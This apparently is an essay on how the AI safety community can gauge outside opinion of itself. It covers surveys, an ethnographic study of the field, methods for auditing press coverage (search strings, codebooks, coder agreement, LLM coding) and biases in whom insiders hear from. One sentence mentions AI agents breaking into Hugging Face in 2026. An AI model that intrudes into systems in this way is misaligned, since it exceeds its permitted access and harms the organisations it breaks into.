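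Respondents also rated nine statements about risk. Most (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. This is the closest either survey comes to measuring opinion of the safety field, and the result is fairly favorable.

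Field found that people who knew the safety concepts worried more about catastrophe, and suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. Insiders will like this explanation because it implies that sceptics only need to read more, but the evidence for it is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with that concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion ((−0.23)² ≈ 0.05).

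Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", 15% thought we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the others. Some of this gap may come from the safety researchers in the sample, most of whom Field recruited through the fellowship. They know the terms because they work on the subject, and they probably chose the subject because they were worried. Their average ratings are all exact sevenths, which suggests that there were seven of them. Given their average rating on this question, none of the seven can have agreed. The 15% is about 4 people out of 26. If all seven safety researchers knew the term, the figure without them would be 4 out of 19, or 21%, and 19 people are too few to base a communications strategy on.

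Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. None of the passages changed opinions much. But only 87 people got that far, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and five minutes of reading is a weak test anyway. The written comments suggest that some sceptics had understood the argument and disagreed with it. One objected that a passage had simply extended a trend line, which "anyone with a scientific brain" knows you can't do, and more reading about instrumental convergence wouldn't answer that objection.

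### How Ahmed and colleagues studied the community

Pollsters can ask only about things they have already thought of. An ethnographer spends time among a group, watches what its members do, reads what they read, and asks about things they take for granted. Some outside scholars study AI risk only through its literature. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025), for example, reviews the unstated assumptions behind existential risk. Scholars can find assumptions in texts this way, but they can't see how someone comes to share them.

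Ahmed and her Princeton colleagues began with the founding texts on existential risk and traced their links to longtermism and EA. Sam Bowman, an academic who had taken leave to work at Anthropic, gave a talk that Ahmed attended. He described the communities that had grown up around these ideas, a point that became central to the research. The team then listed the funded research, fellowships and institutions, and described what the funding produced. They also studied careers advice, including the job board of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with roots in EA.

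The interviews seem to belong mainly to a companion project. Princeton CITP, the university centre where the team worked, announced a talk on two studies, one about the AI safety community's "epistemic culture" and one about the daily work of alignment researchers. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that she and her colleagues had asked alignment researchers what they do every day and how they know they are making progress.

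"Epistemic culture", a term from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, means the practices by which a group produces and passes on knowledge. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, chooses a career in AI risk and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads forum posts about making those models safe. The AI safety community has influenced her reading, her career and her sense of which problems matter. Ahmed and colleagues call the community's efforts to build itself and produce knowledge "mutually reinforcing".

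According to Ahmed, when an AI model exceeds a forecaster's prediction, some people in the field take it as a sign that safety research needs more money. People in the field may regard the forecast as a neutral measurement, but it also helps them recruit and raise funds.

The community's channels for sharing ideas are partly closed. On the podcast, Ahmed said that people post research on forums without peer review and quickly build on one another's posts. At a Stanford workshop in November 2023, she also discussed the Alignment Forum (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*). The forum admits only contributors whom its moderators consider expert, so it does part of a journal's job. Transformer adds that newcomers must earn the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment for a living. Ahmed also observed that the community has set up its own philanthropies,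 think tanks and polling organisations, and that the poll results reach journalists and policymakers.

She asked whether all this might become an "epistemic monoculture" that crowds out other points of view. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use the same phrase for mainstream AI research, so insiders needn't take it as a criticism of them alone. They think standard performance tests pushed mainstream research towards ever-larger models.

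### What insiders replied

The Stanford workshop brought safety researchers together with researchers who study fairness and accountability in AI. Valenzuela and Harding don't name most of the people who responded to Ahmed's talk, so some of the replies may have come from fairness researchers. One reply was that people associate AI safety with the distant future, although rapid progress had led many in the field to focus on dangers that could arrive within five to ten years. This correction was useful because Ahmed had written, in an essay dated the day the workshop opened, that the idea of safety behind the British summit looked to "a future hundreds of years from now". A reader of that essay could easily think insiders were indifferent to people alive today, when many insiders expected the disaster to happen in their own lifetimes.

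Another reply was that neither safety nor fairness research is uniform. Safety researchers disagree about key concepts and which research matters most. Ahmed suggested that fairness researchers could learn from safety researchers' skill at building a community.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, gave safety researchers a reason from their own field to let more people in, based on a mathematical result he had proved with Simon Zhuang. Suppose a system should serve five things you care about but measures only three. As it keeps improving those three, it will take resources from the other two, and under mild assumptions the outcome eventually gets worse without limit. The same applies if the five things are five people's interests, so the two people the system ignores end up worse off than before. Some of the audience doubted that the proof applies to real systems, because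 it assumes that the things people care about are independent of one another.

Someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong. The three comments on the post were about presentation. One reader found the introduction hard to read and couldn't find the main point, the poster explained that someone else had written the paper, and the third comment was about reformatting abstracts.

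### What an ethnographer sees, and what she may get wrong

Ahmed noticed that people wore EA merchandise but told her they didn't really identify as effective altruists and just liked the community. A survey that asked whether they were effective altruists would count them as outsiders. Ahmed concluded that many people mostly want a place to discuss these ideas without stigma. She also noticed that the movement's careers advice had recommended AI safety partly because few people worked on it, which was no longer true once the field had received large sums of money. Insiders who learned that argument years ago may keep repeating it out of habit.

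Her starting point may have made the community look more unified than it is. She said on the podcast that her team began with the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Bankman-Fried's philanthropy. A search that starts with an EA donor's grants will find organisations with ties to EA, but it might never find a professor who uses a government grant to make image classifiers more reliable. A list of people who have published safety papers, whoever funded the work, would be a fairer sampling frame.

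The interviews may also be unbalanced, since people who distrust critics can decline to talk. But Ahmed said that most of her interviewees were "very earnest", which suggests she wasn't only looking for fault.

Ahmed is open about her commitments. She told Overthink that she likes to study technology from a "justice oriented" perspective, and that many researchers dispute the community's work as pseudo-scientific and fear-mongering. UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* describes her view that narratives about AI are political artefacts. Her paper appeared in a special issue with a similar outlook. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors argued that the ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limits what computer science publications can say. Her commitments aren't a reason for insiders to dismiss her findings, because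 many of them, such as the Alignment Forum's entry rule, are easy to check.

Her broader judgments call for more caution. She said on the podcast that the field's bigger names never have to discuss what the world stands to lose if they are wrong. But for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an insider asked other insiders in interviews what big mistakes the community had made. This only partly answers her, because a friendly interviewer who shares the community's basic assumptions may not think to question them.

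The field has also changed since 2022. Ahmed's team began before the release of ChatGPT, and on the podcast she called the community's fears speculative. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, a scholar could no longer call all of those fears speculative. New recruits may never have read *Superintelligence*, and a scholar who repeated the study now could find out which of the old habits they have picked up anyway.

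### Inviting a critic in

The Stanford workshop is a modest example of how to host a critic. University centres organised it, Ahmed spoke first, and the published report includes the objections. But ethnography takes months rather than the hour needed for a talk, and an AI safety organisation that wanted a critical scholar to study it properly would have to give up control in several ways.

The first problem is money. If an AI safety funder chooses the scholar, it will be tempted to choose a gentle one, and her colleagues may assume that she has been bought. At the workshop, the audience raised a similar doubt about a study that asked marginalised groups which rules AI should follow, because Google DeepMind, an AI developer, ran it. A funder could instead give the money to a university, which would select the scholar through a panel without insiders and pay her on fixed dates, whatever she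 writes. Some critics would still refuse the money, but the organisation can offer them access without it.

Access should include things that don't flatter the host, such as rejected grant applications, moderators' decisions and meetings where people disagree. The scholar should choose whom to interview, and managers should never see her notes, or junior staff will tell her only what their managers want to hear. An AI company has to keep some things secret, such as security flaws it hasn't fixed, so both sides should list these in writing before she starts. That way nobody can later declare an embarrassing finding secret.

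The organisation could have a month before publication to point out factual errors. The scholar would decide what to change, and the organisation could publish a reply beside her work. Inviting two scholars with different politics to study the same office separately would be better still. If a critic and an admirer of Silicon Valley both report that nobody in the office questions short timelines, readers can't easily attribute the finding to either scholar's politics.

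Staff should also write down and seal their predictions of the scholar's conclusions before she delivers her draft. If they expect her to call them a cult and she mostly describes tired people who read the same few blogs, they will learn that they misjudged how she sees them and that their reading may be too narrow.

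## Auditing media coverage

Insiders tend to judge their press coverage by the articles they remember, and an article that called them a cult is easy to remember. A media audit shows how common such articles are by systematically coding a defined set of press or online items. Anyone with a newspaper database can study a group's coverage this way, without the permission an ethnographer would need to sit in the group's offices.

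### Choosing the articles

An audit needs a specific question, such as "Between November 2025 and October 2026, what share of the articles about the AI safety community in ten American news outlets portrayed it as a cult or a lobby, and was that share higher than for climate campaigners?" "Is the press against us?" is too vague, since "us" could mean effective altruists or everyone who works on AI safety. The auditor picks the ten outlets before she reads any of the coverage. If she cares about the coverage that reaches congressional aides, she should pick outlets that aides of both parties read, including those insiders dislike.

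An audit also needs the full text of articles. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) started with links to 178,172 articles but could download only 31,252, because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. An audit limited to free articles would miss much of what the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times publish, so a licensed database is worth the money.

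The search string, the list of words that brings an article into the audit, has to include the names that opponents use. According to an essay in Palladium, people who feared extinction from AI first called themselves AI safety advocates. They switched to "AI alignment" when others took over that name, and then lost the new name in the same way. The only widely understood name left was "AI doomers", which their opponents had coined. AFP found that the New York Post had called effective altruism a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller had called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". TPR uses "safetyists". A first version of the string might be:

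`("AI safety" OR "AI alignment" OR "existential risk" OR "effective altruis*" OR longtermis* OR rationalist* OR doomer* OR doomsday OR safetyist*) AND ("artificial intelligence" OR AI)`

The auditor would add the names of the main organisations and people to the search, since a report on Jacob Coxon's resignation might contain none of these terms. A search this broad also returns irrelevant articles. The search for "AI" in *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) returned articles about Air India. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) left the abbreviation out because it matched things like authors' initials.

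The auditor can discard irrelevant articles later, but she won't notice the relevant ones her search missed. To check for those, she could read everything that one friendly and one hostile outlet published about AI in a month, then see how many of the relevant articles her search string finds. If it finds 18 of 20 in the friendly outlet but only 11 of 20 in the hostile one, the audit would make press coverage look more favorable than it is, and the string needs more of the hostile names for the community.

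Suppose 6,000 relevant articles remain. She numbers them and has a computer draw 400 at random, which gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points on any share she estimates. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek et al., 2026) analysed 208 articles from three American newspapers, and a random sample of that size would have a margin of about 7 points. Coverage bunches around events, so most of the 400 would probably come from the autumn of 2026. If she wants to compare coverage before and after the Hugging Face break-in, she should draw a separate sample from each period. News agency reports can appear word for word in a dozen newspapers, and she should count every copy if she is studying what readers see, but only one if she is studying what journalists write.

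### Hostile compared with what?

Piper and Pearman show why the audit should include the question about climate campaigners. They studied 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. About 33% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13–15% elsewhere. They also analysed 4,000 articles from the same outlets that weren't mainly about AI, and about 41% of the North American ones were negative. By this measure, the North American outlets were less negative about AI than about other subjects. Without that comparison, an AI executive might conclude that American journalists are biased against AI.

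An auditor could compare coverage of the AI safety community with articles about climate campaigners or gun-control groups from the same outlets and months. She should name the comparison group before she sees any results, because the community would probably look unpopular beside nurses and popular beside cryptocurrency lobbyists.

### What the coders record

Coders follow a codebook, which lists what to record about each article. They should first record whether the article is about the AI safety community, EA, or the two treated as one. They should then record the tone toward those people separately from what the article claims about the risk, because most measures of tone would class a frightening article about AI as negative, though insiders might be delighted with it.

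They also mark one or more frames, meaning the kind of group that the article makes these people out to be:

- a scientific field that works on a technical problem;
- a lobby that uses money to influence the law;
- a cult with prophets and strange customs;
- doomsayers who spread fear;
- an industry front whose warnings advertise AI products or keep out competitors.

The table applies these entries to five real items. They illustrate the codebook and measure nothing, since nobody drew them at random.

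| Item | About whom | The risk | Tone toward the people | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFP, November 2026 | EA | Takes no side | Mixed | Cult, lobby, doomsayers (critics' words) |
| TPR, September 2026 | AI safety community and EA, separately | Takes no side | Neutral | Scientific field, lobby |
| Palladium | AI safety community | Unproven | Hostile | Doomsayers, lobby |
| Fast Company, 2023 | EA and rationalists | Not a danger from today's AI | Hostile | Cult, doomsayers, industry front |
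| Townhall, September 2026 | AI safety community and its EA funders | Possibly real | Hostile | Doomsayers, lobby |

AFP's report contains some of the harshest words in the table, but AFP was quoting other people. The coders should therefore note who uses each label, especially when it comes from an official, whose attack may be a political act rather than a private opinion. They should also note who gets to speak, which Zai and colleagues call standing. The four people AFP interviewed either lead EA organisations or were attending an EA conference, and all of them defended the movement or its work.

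The Fast Company essayist doubts that AI will wipe out humanity and suspects that effective altruists used the fear of extinction to recover from the FTX scandal, though he has "no doubt" that most of them are sincerely alarmed. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal calls the early worriers "Silicon Valley nerds" but takes seriously the possibility that AI kills everyone. A coder whose only category was "hostile" could apply it to both pieces, which would hide their disagreement about the risk.

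The coders can record separately whether an article mentions the community's funding and whether its author has received any. *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a critic's article in Freethink, found little in-depth reporting on the billionaires who finance EA and the rationalists. Townhall's *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (2026) complains that two of the three reporters behind a TIME cover story have ties to the Tarbell Center, a journalism fellowship with EA-linked donors, and that TIME reportedly didn't tell its readers.

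Critics have also done rough audits of media coverage. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the articles of Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. That may well reflect the donors' interests, but AI reporters often write about safety anyway. Comparing the fellows with AI reporters who had no fellowship would show whether the fellows covered these topics unusually often.

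### Checking that the coders agree

As with the interview transcripts, two people code the same articles separately, and the auditor uses Cohen's kappa to see how far they agree beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Say that both coders read 100 articles and mark each one as hostile or not.

| | Coder B: hostile | Coder B: not hostile |
|---|---|---|
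| **Coder A: hostile** | 50 | 10 |
| **Coder A: not hostile** | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 80 articles, which sounds good. But each calls 60% hostile, so chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and

κ = (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers commonly want at least 0.7 or 0.8, though these thresholds are only conventions. With 100 articles, the estimate has a 95% range of roughly 0.42 to 0.75.

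Kappa is most useful for rare frames. Suppose each coder finds the cult frame in three of the 100 articles, but only one article is on both lists. They still agree on 96 articles, the one they both flagged and the 95 that neither did. They would be expected to agree on about 94 by chance, so kappa is only about 0.31. An auditor who reported "96% agreement" would be hiding her coders' disagreement about what counts as a cult frame. She should have them discuss the disputed articles, rewrite the definition, and test it on new articles, including extra ones that use words like "cult" or "prophet".

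### Letting a language model do the coding

At ten minutes per article, 800 articles take each coder about 130 hours. A language model can code tens of thousands with far less human labor, but someone has to check its work against human coding. Two studies that used overlapping methods show how much the results can vary.

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used GPT-4o to summarise the AI harms mentioned in news articles. Two of the researchers then sorted 1,060 of these summaries into categories and agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97. They had developed some of the categories themselves, so people working only from the written definitions would probably have agreed less.

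GPT-4o then sorted the same summaries and did much worse, with an F1 score of 0.60. F1 combines precision (the share of items the model puts in a category that belong there) with recall (the share of items belonging there that it finds), and a perfect score is 1. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* reports that the same model scored 0.90 on a similar task, using articles from the same months. That study used seven broad categories, whereas Allaham and colleagues used twelve, and the choice of categories is probably the main reason for the gap. So an auditor can't rely on another study's score, even if she uses the same model.

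Errors in a count can cancel out. If the model marks 100 articles as using the cult frame and its precision is 65%, then 65 of them really use it. If its recall is 70%, those 65 are 70% of all the articles that use the frame, so the true total is about 93. The model's count of 100 is close to that, even though about a third of the articles it marked don't use the frame. But this works only if the model makes similar errors across outlets. A model that misses sarcasm, for example, could undercount hostility in the outlets that are most sarcastic about the AI safety community.

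The auditor could have two people code 500 randomly chosen articles. She would use 200 of them to improve the model's instructions and keep the other 300 for a final test, with separate scores for each frame and for left- and right-leaning outlets. Varying the wording of the instructions and using more than one model also helps. Piper and Pearman used two models and eight versions of their prompt, and found only low to moderate agreement between the models on which moral keywords were most common. It is also better not to rely on a single company's model because several big developers of these models appear in the coverage as targets or employers of insiders.

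People still need to code some entries by hand. Zai and colleagues hand-coded newspaper articles about AI and compared the results with an older kind of automated analysis. The software identified topics fairly reliably but often missed the position a speaker took. It also overestimated the role of politicians, because it counted the names in an article, and journalists name many politicians who never speak in it.

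### What researchers have counted so far

The published counts seem to cover only AI as an issue, and nobody appears to have counted articles about the AI safety community or EA. In *NYT: What If Charity Shouldn't Be Optimized?*, an EA Forum discussion, one insider wrote that most online articles about EA had always been negative and that the negative share used to exceed 80%, but gave no source.

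Existential risk takes up little of the coverage. Allaham and colleagues found it in 7.24% of 16,312 articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Those 16,312 include only articles in which the model detected some harm. If none of the other articles mentioned existential risk, it appeared in less than 3% of all 42,853 articles collected.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* reports that 20% of American articles were about "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that includes chatbots that are easy to trick as well as the loss of human control. Allaham and colleagues noticed that left-leaning outlets tended to write about the tricked chatbots and right-leaning ones about extinction. The share of articles on existential risk was also highest in right-leaning outlets, at 9.1%, compared with 6.8% in left-leaning ones. This may surprise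 insiders who have been reading Townhall since September 2026, but the data end before Trump's second term.

Counting articles by label can also suggest that outlets share a concern when they are writing about different things. In the American data, right-leaning outlets covered AI and discrimination or toxic content most often (36% of their articles, against 25% in left-leaning outlets). Many of the right-leaning outlets' examples concerned AI that was supposedly biased against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour.

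Older studies found that coverage was friendly to the industry. Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of reporting in six British outlets. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that in 2018 nearly 60% of articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from the industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Zai and colleagues studied Swiss, German, British and American newspapers from November 2020 to November 2022 and also found that business people and scientists featured prominently and that most positions were favourable.

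Media coverage of AI grew hugely after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) warns that almost any subject close to AI got more space afterwards. An insider who counts hostile articles will therefore find more than in 2021, even if they make up a smaller share of coverage.

More recent coverage in North America does emphasise danger. Piper and Pearman found that articles there were 15 percentage points more likely than articles elsewhere to carry a cautionary lesson about AI. The gap shrank to 5 points after they adjusted for the North American articles' more negative tone, and they conclude that much of the caution reflects the region's generally negative reporting. Their comparison group supports this, but the adjustment may go too far. Warnings about AI make an article's tone more negative, so adjusting for tone also removes some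 of the difference in how often articles warn about AI.

All the data in these studies stop by October 2024, so they can't show how journalists covered the events of 2026.

### Why insiders shouldn't be the coders

An insider auditing media coverage would know the subject and work for free, but would probably see more hostility than is there. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed students the same American television reports about the 1982 massacre in Beirut's Sabra and Shatila refugee camps. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, while pro-Arab students thought they were biased in its favour. Each side also remembered more negative than positive references to itself, and expected the reports to turn neutral viewers against it. Psychologists now call this the hostile media effect.

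The two sides disagreed partly about what the reports contained and partly about what fair reports would have looked like. Someone who is sure that her side is right can see equal treatment as bias. An insider who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may resent an article that gives half its space to a sceptic, and the sceptic may resent that the article takes the idea seriously. The students who knew more about the events saw more bias.

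The New York Times has received complaints from both directions. In the EA Forum discussion, an insider who had spoken to the reporter was disappointed that an article on charity repeated old criticisms of EA without scrutiny. The Blaze's *The New York Times is grasping at straws* accuses the same paper of going easy on rationalists and effective altruists. These complaints are about different articles and either could be justified, so they don't test the effect.

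The coders should therefore be people with no stake in AI safety, such as journalism students. The auditor can remove the names of outlets and reporters from the articles and wait until the coding is finished to tell the students who is paying. She could then give 100 of those articles to a group of insiders and 100 to a group of critics. If the students call 30% of the insiders' articles hostile and the insiders call 55% hostile, the organisation has learned roughly how far to discount its staff's impressions of the press.

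### Twenty tweets

Collecting examples is much quicker than an audit, and insiders often do it. A forum user posted roughly 20 screenshots of tweets, nearly all attacking AI safety, and asked whether the field's image could be improved. He thought that many of the tweets were poorly reasoned but that AI researchers were sharing them.

This is a convenience sample, meaning he took what was easy to find. It still proves that such attacks exist, and an auditor could use it to find frames and insults that her codebook lacks. A few of the tweets may also be right, and a good criticism is worth answering even if it's rare. One commenter thought many of the tweets had a point.

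But the collection can't show how common the attacks were, whether they were increasing, or what most AI researchers thought. He had set out to find attacks, so he would have found 20 whether they made up 1% or 90% of tweets on the subject. Another commenter said he could probably find similar tweets about Mother Teresa. Someone else found the tweets mild by Twitter's standards and took them as a sign of unusually good public relations. Nobody had collected tweets about any other movement for comparison, so readers could find the collection either alarming or reassuring.

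A search can be unrepresentative even when nobody is looking for attacks. More than a year after FTX collapsed, two people on an EA forum argued about how much the scandal still hurt the movement, and each searched Twitter for effective altruism. One used Twitter's default order, which seemed to favour accounts he followed, and didn't see FTX mentioned until the 36th tweet. The other sorted by date and found three mentions in the first ten. When the first person also sorted by date, he found no mention in 40 tweets. He guessed that the results depended on what people were discussing that day.

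To measure hostility on Twitter, a researcher would have to collect every tweet from several months that matched a fixed list of terms, draw a random sample, and code it the same way as the newspaper articles. Even then, she would learn how common hostility is among tweets, not among Twitter users, because a few people write a large share of the tweets.

### Press tone and public opinion

An audit finding that 60% of articles about EA were hostile would not show that most people dislike EA. In early 2025, only 1–2% of American adults could show that they knew what EA was. The others had not read those articles or had forgotten them, so the articles gave them little to base an opinion on. A hostile article can also make its readers more curious or more sympathetic, particularly if they dislike the outlet.

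Researchers aren't sure how much the tone of coverage affects attitudes, even toward well-known groups. In *Assessing the Effect of Media Tone on Attitudes toward Muslims*, Bleich, Carpenter and van der Veen (2021) wrote that the link between tone and attitudes was "not well established" for Muslims or for social groups in general. They tested it by having people read articles whose tone they had measured. Such an experiment shows how an article affects the people who read it, but most people will never open an article about the AI safety community.

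After FTX collapsed, EA had months of bad press. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism at the time concluded from surveys of the public, students and effective altruists that the collapse hadn't changed sentiment much overall. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* quotes him but disputes that the damage was small, because measures of activity in the movement had clearly worsened. These findings can both be true, because people who had never heard of EA had no opinion of it to change, while donors and volunteers did and were also the most likely to read the articles.

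For the same reason, the tone of press coverage may matter more with officials than with voters. A congressional aide who has never heard of a safety group will probably search for its name before agreeing to a meeting, and she may read the first three articles that come up.

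## Whom insiders hear from

Insiders who have never seen a poll, an interview study or a media audit still have an impression of what outsiders think. They got it from the people who talk to them, write to them, or post where insiders can see it. Those people are a biased sample of outsiders because nobody chose them at random.

### One public, two impressions

Rethink Priorities found that, of the very few Americans who knew what EA was in early 2025, roughly 70% liked it, 20% disliked it and 10% were neutral, but nobody knows the split for the AI safety community.

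In a hypothetical AI safety organisation, one employee runs the social media account and another runs the fellowship programme. In this example, critics post ten times as often as everyone else, and the employee who runs the fellowship meets supporters ten times as often as she meets anyone else.

| Opinion | People | Posts the first colleague reads | Conversations the second colleague has |
|---|---|---|---|
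| Positive | 70 | 70 | 700 |
| Neutral | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Negative | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 280 | 730 |
| **Impression** | **70% positive** | **71% negative** (200 ÷ 280) | **96% positive** (700 ÷ 730) |

The first colleague thinks the movement has an image crisis and the second thinks it has no image problem, though both accurately report what they heard.

The tenfold rates are assumptions, but much lower rates would also distort the picture. If critics post four times as often as everyone else, they write half of all posts (20 × 4 = 80, as many as the other 80 people write). Reading more posts doesn't help, since 2,800 from the same people would be as lopsided as 280. If both distortions affected the same channel, 77% of what came through it would be positive (700 ÷ 910), which is close to the truth only because the two errors happen to offset each other.

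If insiders knew the rates, they could correct the distortion by counting each critic's post as a tenth of a post, much as pollsters weight their respondents. But they don't know the rates, and no weight can recover the opinions of people who never speak. If 1–2% of adults know of the movement, the other 98–99%, like Dana, the bus driver, have nothing to say about it. Akshyae Singh, who trains online creators to talk about AI safety, writes in *The AI safety movement needs normies* (Transformer, April 2026) that outside Silicon Valley and Washington the usual response is "Who are you guys?"

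### Friends and colleagues

People tend to associate with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. *Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks* (Lee, Karimi and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 300 people in the United States, Germany and South Korea about traits such as smoking and giving to charity. Participants said whether they had each trait, how many of the people they knew had it, and how common they thought it was in their country. The researchers divided each national guess by the true figure, so someone who thought 60% of people smoke when 40% do would score 1.5.

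Among participants whose contacts mostly resembled them, members of a minority tended to overestimate the minority's size, while members of the majority tended to underestimate it. The errors were larger for smaller minorities. Lee and colleagues also simulated networks in which newcomers prefer to link to people like themselves. Much the same errors appeared when everyone reported only what they saw around them, so vanity and wishful thinking aren't needed to explain the errors.

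The distortion can be very large for a tiny group. If 1.5% of adults know what EA is and all of an insider's friends do, knowledge of EA is about 67 times as common among her friends as in the country (1 ÷ 0.015). She knows her friends are unusual, so she is unlikely to conclude that everybody has heard of EA, but she may correct for this too much or too little.

Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (*Social sampling explains apparent biases in judgments of social environments*, 2012) studied how people make this correction, using a panel drawn at random from the Dutch population register. 1,646 people answered questions about ten aspects of their lives, such as income, health and number of friends, and estimated what percentage of the Dutch population fell into each of seven levels for each aspect. Three months later, 1,416 people made the same estimates for their own social circle, meaning adults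 they had met face to face at least twice that year.

The participants knew their own circles well. Because the participants were representative of the country, their circles should on average have resembled it too, and they mostly did. Their estimates of the population were less accurate. *A Sampling Model of Social Judgment*, a later paper by the same researchers, reports a typical correlation with the true figures of 0.87 for the circles and 0.57 for the population estimates.

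In the 2012 model, people start from the share they see in their circle and move it towards an even split between the possible answers:

estimate = even share + s × (share in own circle − even share).

The researchers set s to 0.5, which puts the estimate halfway between the share a person sees among her contacts and an even share. With seven income levels, the even share is 14.3%, so someone who sees 10% of her contacts at the lowest level would estimate 14.3 + 0.5 × (10 − 14.3) ≈ 12.1% for the country. The model did better than the theory that people flatter themselves, which can't explain why participants overestimated other people's incomes and wealth.

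The same correction would affect the two imaginary colleagues differently. With three possible opinions, the even share is 33.3%. The colleague who runs the fellowship hears 96% praise and would guess that 65% of people like the movement, slightly below the true 70%. The one who reads 71% criticism would guess that 52% dislike it, when only 20% do. So the correction removes the first colleague's complacency but leaves much of the second's alarm. It removes the complacency partly by luck, because the movement in the example really is popular. If only 40 of the 100 people liked it and 50 disliked it, the colleague who runs the fellowship would still guess that 60% liked it. Galesic and colleagues also tested the model on things like income, not on opinions of a movement.

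Hecht, Pachur and Schulze (2024) found in *People Discount Digital Social Information in Social Sampling* that people give less weight to online contacts than to offline ones when they judge how common something is. An insider who does this will be less alarmed by hostile posts than the example suggests.

The later paper by Galesic and colleagues instead describes people correcting their estimate of the country by leaving out some of the contacts who most resemble them. Suppose 60% of voters support the red party, but 72 of a red voter's 100 contacts do. She sets aside the ten most like her, which leaves 62 red voters out of 90, or 69%. She then fails to recall a tenth of those red voters, so she counts about 56 out of 90, or 62%, which is close to the truth. The correction works here because her circle is only moderately unusual. If 95 of her 100 contacts voted red, the same steps would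 give 85%.

In the Dutch data, people whose social circles were more representative of the country made better estimates (a correlation of 0.30). The size of the circle mattered less (0.19). Both correlations are weak, but they suggest that an insider who wants to understand the public would learn more from a few friends in other lines of work than from fifty more contacts at AI safety conferences.

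Insiders would still make some mistakes even if their friends were a fair sample of outsiders, because people also misjudge those they know. For *Socializing social sampling models*, Giese and Hoffmann (2023) recruited nearly all the first-year psychology students at a German university, 104 of whom completed both rounds of the study. The students described their own habits and those of their acquaintances in the year group. In the first round, they thought that their acquaintances had about 7.5 alcoholic drinks a week, while the acquaintances reported 5.6. Some acquaintances may have under-reported their drinking. But the students also thought that their acquaintances studied for 7 hours a week outside university, when the reported figure was 11, and half a year later they overestimated their acquaintances' study time instead.

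### People who leave and people who want something

Insiders rarely hear from people who came to two meetings and never returned. Suppose 100 people take an introductory course on AI safety. Thirty stay involved, of whom 27 think well of the community, and 70 drift away, of whom 21 do. An organiser who asks the people still around will find 90% approval, but the true figure is 48%. (These numbers are invented too.)

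An anonymous commenter on Transformer's website complained that ordinary people who join AI safety organisations without believing in doom end up feeling "crazy or ostracized". One comment can't show how common this is. An organisation could find out more by writing, preferably through an outsider, to everyone who dropped out of its programmes or turned down its job offers. People who looked at the community's website and decided not to apply are harder to find, and there may be many more of them.

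People who want a grant or a job do talk to insiders, but they have a reason to be polite. Michael Levine of Open Philanthropy wrote that its staff joked about the saying "If you want money, ask for advice". People would ask them to brainstorm or join an advisory board and insist they only wanted feedback. A grantmaker who takes such requests at face value will think outsiders value her judgment more than they do. She will also overestimate their support for the community's plans if she takes their praise at face value.

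Because there are few funders, a researcher who offends one has few other places to apply, so she may share her criticism only with friends or post it anonymously. The funder hears praise while the colleague who runs its social media account reads complaints, and some of both may come from the same person. Politeness also skews what advocates hear from officials.

### How narrow the community's circle is

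The best figures on who knows the movement are about EA and come from Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey. It found that American men were two to three times as likely as women to know what EA is, so men make up roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the people who do. Awareness was highest between the ages of 25 and 45 and rose with income. Among people who had been to university, it was higher for those who had attended certain elite institutions.

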